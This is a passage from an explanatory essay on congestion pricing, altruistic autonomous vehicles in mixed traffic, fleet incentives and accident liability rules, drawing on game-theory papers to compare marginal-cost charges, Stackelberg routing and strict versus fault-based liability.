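| None | 2.5 | 1.577 | 9.58 | 2.36 |
| Marginal-cost | 3 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Minimises the price of anarchy | 2.012 | 2.012 | 5.10 | 5.10 |

The two ratios in the last row are equal for any convex costs that never fall as load increases. Chandan and colleagues prove this with a game that has only one equilibrium, which is therefore both the worst and the best.

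They also show that only the marginal-cost charge achieves a price of stability of 1. Suppose several agents have to use a road and one more can choose between it and a private alternative. If the charge on the road exceeds the harm this agent would add, the agent will take some alternatives even when the group would be better off with it on the road. If the charge is too low, the agent will refuse some alternatives that would be better for the group. In both cases no better equilibrium exists, so the price of stability is above 1.

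The better charge depends on whether somebody can choose the equilibrium. An airspace authority that proposes a complete schedule could propose the optimal one, and with marginal-cost charges no operator with a single aircraft would gain by leaving it. If nobody can choose the equilibrium, the charge that minimises the price of anarchy gives the better guarantee. But if an authority adopted this charge and later gained the power to choose the equilibrium, even the best one available might have a total of about twice the optimum.

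Equilibrium selection is most useful when the worst equilibrium is very bad. For linear costs without charges, Chandan and colleagues prove that if the worst equilibrium costs τ times the optimum, the best equilibrium costs at most (13 − 4τ)/3 times the optimum. At τ = 2.5 this bound is 1, so the best equilibrium is optimal, as in the three-agent game.

Fixed charges do nearly as well as charges that vary with traffic. For a resource with cost $\alpha x^2 + \beta x + \gamma$, Paccagnan and colleagues find that the best fixed charge is $3\alpha$, which limits the price of anarchy to 5.33, compared with 5.10 for the best variable charge. These bounds also hold for agents that keep learning, provided their regret vanishes when charges are included in their costs.

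None of these bounds applies when the cost is purely the risk from other vehicles. If each resource in the three-agent game costs *x* − 1, the marginal-cost charge is also *x* − 1, which doubles every cost and changes no decision, so the ratio remains infinite. A flat charge of 1.5 per resource would end the bad equilibrium, because staying on a long route would then cost 6.5 and switching would cost 6. The flat charge works only because the risky routes use more resources.

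### Cars that count delay to others

A developer could instead program its cars to minimise everyone's total cost. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) proves that when such altruistic cars share roads with selfish human drivers, each one behaves at equilibrium as if it paid the marginal-cost charge. If all vehicles were altruistic, the outcome would be optimal, but a mixture can be worse than having only selfish drivers.

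Suppose half of the traffic is automated and can use road A, which always takes 1.99 hours, or road B. The other half is human-driven and can use road B or road C, which always takes 1 hour. Road B takes 2*x* hours when a share *x* of all traffic uses it. If everyone is selfish, the automated cars take B, the human-driven cars take C, and every trip takes an hour.

Now suppose the automated cars are altruistic. A trip on road B takes 1 hour and adds another hour of delay for others, so the altruistic cars choose A. Human drivers immediately fill the space on B, where the trip again takes an hour. The humans gain nothing, and the average trip now takes almost 1.5 hours. The altruistic cars calculated the benefit of leaving B as if the human drivers' routes were fixed. Something similar may happen within one lane when a car leaves a generous gap and another driver cuts in.

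*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* proves that this is the worst case for linear costs on networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. The paper gives the largest possible increase for polynomial costs of degree *p* as a factor of

$$1 + p\,\min(s,\,1-s),$$

where *s* is the selfish share. With an even split, that is 1.5 for linear costs, more than the 4/3 by which selfish traffic can exceed the optimum. With 5% altruistic cars it is only 1.05.

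Altruism never raises the total on parallel roads that are open to everyone, and Yi and Wei show that the same is true of sets of such roads joined end to end. If each agent picks one resource with a linear cost, and a share α of the agents are altruistic, *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) bounds the price of anarchy at (4 − 2α)/(3 − α). This falls from 4/3 with no altruists to 1.2 with half and 1 with all. But on a version of Braess's network with an extra road, Yi and Wei find that the total rises until about 5% of the cars are altruistic.

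They also find that altruistic cars have no effect if all routes take the same time when empty and delays grow with the same power of traffic, because altruistic and selfish cars then rank the routes identically. The same holds for collision risk if it comes only from encounters between pairs of vehicles and the routes are otherwise equally good.

One might expect a central controller to do better than separate altruistic cars. Yi and Wei prove that it reaches the same equilibrium when it and the human drivers choose at the same time. It may do better if it commits first. In one such strategy, the controller sends a share α of the optimal traffic down every road and lets human drivers respond. Kolarich and Mehr (2022), in *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks*, cite a bound for linear costs and a single type of vehicle,

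$$\frac{(1+\sqrt{1-\alpha})^2}{1+2\sqrt{1-\alpha}},$$

which is 1.31 if the controller has 10% of the traffic and 1.21 if it has half. Their own paper extends the strategy to automated cars that take up less room than human-driven ones. The controller doesn't have to be at an equilibrium, but the human drivers do.

### Fleets that already count part of the harm

A company with a share *s* of the traffic, like a drone operator with many aircraft, already bears that share of the harm its cars do to other vehicles, so the right charge is $(1-s)\,x\,r'(x)$. A full charge would count part of the harm twice. A fleet that owned all 1,000 cars on the safe and fast roads would send 500 down the fast road without any charge. With the full charge it would send only 250, and the total would rise from 997.5 to 998.1 hours.

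Even a monopoly fleet doesn't behave like a planner in every respect. *Congestion and incentives in the age of driverless fleets* (Boffa, Fedele and Iozzi, 2023) models a monopoly that can assign its customers to a fast or a slow lane, which differ only in how much traffic they carry. Some travellers mind congestion more than others. When everyone travels, a planner would put 61% of travellers in the slow lane, but the monopoly puts 79% there because an emptier fast lane lets it charge a higher premium.

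If the fleet makes up half of the traffic or less, independent travellers move to whichever lane is faster and the difference disappears. Boffa and colleagues find that the best policy is to charge independent travellers for the congestion they cause and to apply a combination of tax and subsidy to the fleet.

Their model leaves out accidents. A fleet operator might find it harder to sell a safer lane than a faster one, since passengers notice delay more easily than risk. The operator also has no more reason than the owner of a single car to protect pedestrians, because they are outside the fleet however large it is. A company counts harm within its own fleet whether or not traffic is at an equilibrium, but the effect on total harm depends on how its rivals respond.

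### Liability as a charge for crashes

The law already charges for risk, but only after someone is harmed. Under *strict liability*, whoever causes the harm pays for it, no matter how careful they were. Under a *fault-based* rule, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires.

Strict liability works best when the people harmed are not players in the game. The drone operators in the earlier example flew over a housing estate to save a minute per flight. If they had to pay for the harm to residents, they would take the route over the river. Under a fault-based rule, they would owe nothing as long as they flew lawfully and carefully.

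When two vehicles collide, each helps to cause the other's loss. *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2020) concludes that strict liability for manufacturers would tend to leave accident risk about where it would be with no liability, and proposes a form of strict liability in which the damages go to the state. Suppose a crash costs a truck's owner 1 and a car's owner 9. If each side pays the other's damages, the truck's side bears 9 and the car's side bears 1. If the damages go to the state instead, neither side is compensated for its own loss, so each bears the full 10.

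| Rule | Truck's owner bears | Car's owner bears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No liability | 1 | 9 |
| Each pays for the other's loss | 9 | 1 |
| Each bears its own loss and pays the other's to the state | 10 | 10 |

If the two vehicles suffered equal losses of 5, the first two rules would be identical, with each owner bearing 5. Only the third rule makes both owners take the whole harm into account. Its expected payment equals the marginal-cost charge, and *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) describes Shavell's proposal as effectively a Pigouvian tax on accidents. Nobody has to estimate *r*(*x*), and the payment matches the harm whether or not traffic is at an equilibrium. But victims get nothing from the other party and need their own insurance.

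Making each car pay for all the harm in a crash doesn't settle which car should give way. At the unmarked crossing, a crash cost each car 100, and payments to the state would raise that to 200. Both developers would have more reason to avoid a crash, but each could still rely on the other's car to yield.

Liability based on fault can settle which car yields. Suppose the law gives priority to the car on the right, and a car that fails to yield must pay for both cars' losses. The car with priority then does best to go whatever the other does, so the other faces a cost of 200 if it goes and 1 if it yields. The developers don't have to start at an equilibrium, since each needs only to know the rule and expect the other to respond to its own costs. But full compensation also leaves the car with priority no financial incentive to brake for one that fails to yield. *Comparative negligence*, which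 divides the loss according to how far each party fell short of the required care, restores some of that incentive.

Fault-based rules are weaker where careful driving still carries risk. If everyone on the fast road drives with the required care, nobody is at fault in a crash and each driver bears their own loss, so all 1,000 cars would still take that road.

Di and colleagues model comparative negligence in mixed traffic. A lawmaker sets the standards of care, a manufacturer then chooses how good its cars' sensors are, and human drivers choose how careful to be. The probability of a crash falls as the sum of both parties' care rises, so more care by one makes care by the other less valuable.

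In their baseline simulation, with equal standards for both, the manufacturer improves its sensors as the automated share of traffic rises to about 70%, and human drivers become less careful around automated cars. They are also less careful around those cars than around each other. This agrees with the short gaps drivers accept when they cut in ahead of Waymo cars. But the researchers chose parameters to give the model exactly one equilibrium, so it cannot show what liability does when developers have trained their cars for different equilibria.

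### Where liability charges too little

A developer usually pays nothing when its car causes a near miss. If an aggressive merge leads to a crash once in a million times, the developer pays nothing for the other 999,999 merges. The expected payment may still be right, and a developer could add it to the reward function, but a policy that learned only from actual payments would almost never encounter one. The developer also never pays for the braking and delay that the merge imposes on the car behind. A policy would encounter charges far more often if each near miss incurred one, but developers would first have to agree on what counts as a near miss, and they don't yet agree even on a safe distance.

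Other harm has no identifiable cause. A court is unlikely to trace a collision between two cars to a truck that passed a minute earlier, or a conflict between two drones to a third drone's avoidance manoeuvre. A marginal-cost charge doesn't require tracing individual crashes, because it depends on how average harm changes with traffic. Available estimates of that relationship are imprecise, but the two-road example suggests that even half the right charge can achieve most of the gain.

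Insurance can also separate what a company pays from how its vehicles behave. A company with a fixed annual premium pays nothing extra that year if its vehicles behave more aggressively. If the insurer raises the premium after more crashes, the company does pay more, but only after the crashes have happened.

Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* describes a proposed national fund, financed by assessments on the makers of highly automated vehicles, that would compensate injured people without proof of fault. The fund's effect on safety would depend on how it set the assessments. If each maker paid according to its market share, a company with a fifth of the market would pay only a fifth of the cost of any extra injuries its cars caused.
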